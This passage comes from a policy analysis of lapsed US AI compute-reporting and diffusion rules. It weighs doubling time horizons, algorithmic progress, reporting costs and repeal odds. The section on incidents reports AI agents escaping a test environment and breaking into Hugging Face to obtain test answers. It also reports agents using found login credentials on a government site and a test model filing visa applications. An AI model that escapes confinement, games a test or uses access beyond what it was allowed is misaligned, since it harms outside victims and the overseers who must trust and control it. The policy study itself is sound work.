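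Going from 110 minutes to 16 hours is almost a ninefold increase, or a little over three doublings in under 13 months. That is a doubling about every four months, or faster if the true figure for Mythos is higher. The average since 2019 had been about seven months. Over an 18-month lapse, the horizon would grow about sixfold at the older pace and about 23-fold at the recent one.

METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements, but METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set and got results that were generally within the earlier margins of error. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents do worse on messier work, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do two days of someone's job. Security officials would still want to know about such growth in programming and cybersecurity abilities.

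Algorithmic progress also makes old thresholds less useful. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 times a year. At the low estimate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 5.2 over an 18-month lapse, so a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 2 × 10^25 at the end. At the high estimate, it would take about 2 × 10^23. In either case, a government that restored the 2023 threshold unchanged would miss a model that the threshold was meant to catch. The high estimate looks extreme, and the wide range shows how poorly researchers can measure this progress.

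How much harm a lapse does depends on whether a government can undo what happens during it. Barnett considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, losing track of existing chips difficult to reverse, and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and no one yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

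On this classification, the gap in American cluster reports has probably done limited damage so far. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and officials could still find them. Chips that went to small foreign buyers during the gap would be harder to trace. Barnett also argues that nobody can recognise a point of no return in advance, so he advises governments to act early. If he is right, a government can't safely assume that the first 18 months of a term are harmless.

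### Whether a need arose during the gap

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google tried to breach companies, universities or government bodies, and sometimes succeeded. In the most serious case OpenAI found, its agents escaped from a closed test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test.

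The known harm was small. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) mentions limited financial damage and no injuries. But officials suddenly needed to know which models could do this, how well developers had confined them, and whether it had happened before. Biden's reporting duties, as BIS proposed them in 2024, would have given officials some of these answers.

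| What officials needed to know | Would the 2023 duties have told them? |
|---|---|
| That a company was training a powerful unreleased model | Yes, if training took more than 10^26 operations |
| How well the model could find and exploit software flaws | Yes, if the company had tested this |
| How securely the company confined the model during tests | Only if BIS asked |
| That the company's agents had broken into an outside system | No duty to report incidents as they happened |
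| How long the company took to notice and respond | Only if BIS asked |

The third row shows a gap in the original design. The security measures that companies had to report were mainly meant to stop attackers from breaking in, rather than to prevent the model from escaping, as it did in July 2026.

BIS could have asked about that anyway. The draft regulation in the Federal Register (2024) would have let it ask companies about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security" and required them to answer within 30 days. One of the quarterly notices would have been due on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If BIS had sent follow-up questions as soon as OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, it could have had compulsory answers by about 20 August.

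Lawmakers had to rely on letters instead. OpenAI answered one on 31 August, but the Office of Rep. Casar called the response "insufficient" in a follow-up because the company had not released the logs he requested. An individual member of Congress can't compel a company to hand over its logs.

The state laws didn't help much either. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They conclude that the July attack arguably didn't qualify. Even if it did, the company would have had to report little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI did inform the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The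 EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Federal agencies sometimes learned late about events on their own websites. One OpenAI agent used login credentials it had found online to retrieve public data from the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, the agency that would have received the 2023 reports. OpenAI said in September that in recent weeks it had notified the agencies involved, although the events took place in the summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

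A need did arise, and the revoked duties would have met perhaps half of it. They would have warned officials of the capability, but would not have given them prompt notice of the break-ins or the power to stop the tests. The diffusion rule would have contributed almost nothing, because it dealt with where chips and weights went, and in this case American developers were testing their own models.

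### Is the cover too fragile to count on?

A pessimist can read this record as a reason to give up on compute rules as insurance. If nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance, the rules have to be in place all the time, and a 0.36 chance of surviving two elections falls far short of that. Policy can also change within a single administration. In May 2026, after the president dropped an AI order before signing it, Lawfare published a warning against governing the technology "by impulse". The president signed a revised version weeks later.

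A reporting rule that might lapse can still be worth having as insurance if it costs little, though the pessimist is right that nobody should skip other precautions because it exists. BIS estimated that its reports would take 5,000 hours a year, which comes to $1 million for the whole industry at an assumed $200 an hour. Companies would stop paying this whenever a president suspended the reporting duty, so a rule that lapsed would cost less as well as protect less.

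Unlike the reporting rule, the diffusion rule would have required approved operators to spend heavily on security before they received any chips under their new status. An early repeal would have wasted much of that money. The risk of repeal is therefore a much stronger objection to rules with large upfront costs than to cheap reporting requirements.

The evidence for fragility is also weaker than it looks, because both repeals came from one change of government. The same president, who generally disliked his predecessor's AI policy, made or approved both decisions. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge, estimates the chance that an outcome will recur as (number of times it happened + 1) ÷ (number of trials + 2). Two independent repeals in two trials would give 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Counting the two repeals as one, because they came from a single change of government, gives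 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, which would raise the chance of surviving two elections from 0.36 to 0.44.

Even 0.67 is probably too high for compute rules in general, because a sample of repealed measures leaves out the China controls and the foundry rule, which survived the same change of government. But their survival is equally weak evidence, because it also comes from one transition.

### Was it a fair test?

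A more forgiving reading is that the 2025 transition tested two unfinished systems. Officials had no record of useful warnings to show their new superiors, and companies had not built their routines around either measure. On this view, the two cases show that a new president will drop a predecessor's unfinished plans, which is unsurprising, and they offer little evidence about whether a reporting system with five years of data would survive.

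Much of this is right, and it is a good reason to distrust 0.8 as the probability that an established rule is repealed after a change of party. If completing a system cut that probability to 0.4, the system's chance of surviving an election would rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

But it is normal for a new president to inherit an unfinished system. Suppose a reporting system takes two years to go from a presidential order to routine operation, and presidents are equally likely to start one at any point in a four-year term. Half of all such systems would then be unfinished at the next inauguration. Biden signed his order with less than 15 months of his term left, and issued the diffusion rule with a week left. A buyer of insurance has to account for the months before the cover starts, and for these two measures those months were nearly all the time they existed.

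Finishing the work would also not have removed the main reasons for repeal, such as the diffusion rule's ranking of friendly countries. But after a few years of reports, the reporting requirements might have gained some supporters, such as security officials who used the reports.

### Do the functions return once danger is visible?

On an optimistic reading, governments restore these functions when they see a reason to. CIO Dive wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos "upended the White House's calculus on AI". The announcement led to the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. Members of Congress responded with bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes one of them, the Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. It also describes a bipartisan proposal for independent security audits.

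The administration went further in October. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) presents this as a more active stance by the administration. Days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for such reports.

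Voters may keep up the pressure. Lau and colleagues cite a November exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. House members from both parties have since formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response.

Visible danger clearly produces a response. The October demand goes beyond the 2023 duties by covering incidents. But announcing a demand does not put a reporting system into operation. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. A year earlier, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had predicted that voluntary information-sharing would probably be insufficient as transparency became more costly for companies. The functions that came back also closely follow the incidents. They concern cyberattacks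 and misbehaving models, while training plans and domestic clusters, which played no visible part in the news, remain unreported.

One objection is that insurance restored after the harm doesn't protect against it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made a similar point in June when he said the new order "can't undo the years wasted". He was talking about the government's cybersecurity defences more broadly, but the complaint also applies to the reports that BIS never collected.

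Whether the objection is decisive depends on the order of events. A rule adopted after a small accident can still be in time to prevent a larger one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett wrote with two colleagues, includes a plan for leaders who act only after substantial harm, in which they first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute. This plan comes too late to prevent the first disaster, and it depends on there being something left to protect.

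The optimistic reading therefore holds only if the time between the first clear warning and the serious harm is longer than the time a government takes to respond. We don't know how long the gap between warning and harm will be. On the government's response, there was still no working federal duty to report incidents at the end of November, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and METR's time horizon has recently been doubling about every four months. Some warnings also get no response. Fortune (2026) notes that people had often dismissed earlier predictions of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist.

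It also depends on someone outside the company being able to see the warning. Hugging Face detected the July attack and announced it five days before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. If a model had caused trouble only on its developer's machines, no outside victim would have been able to report it. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Officials would need the company's reports to learn of a danger from this internal use, so they couldn't wait for the danger to become visible before requiring them.
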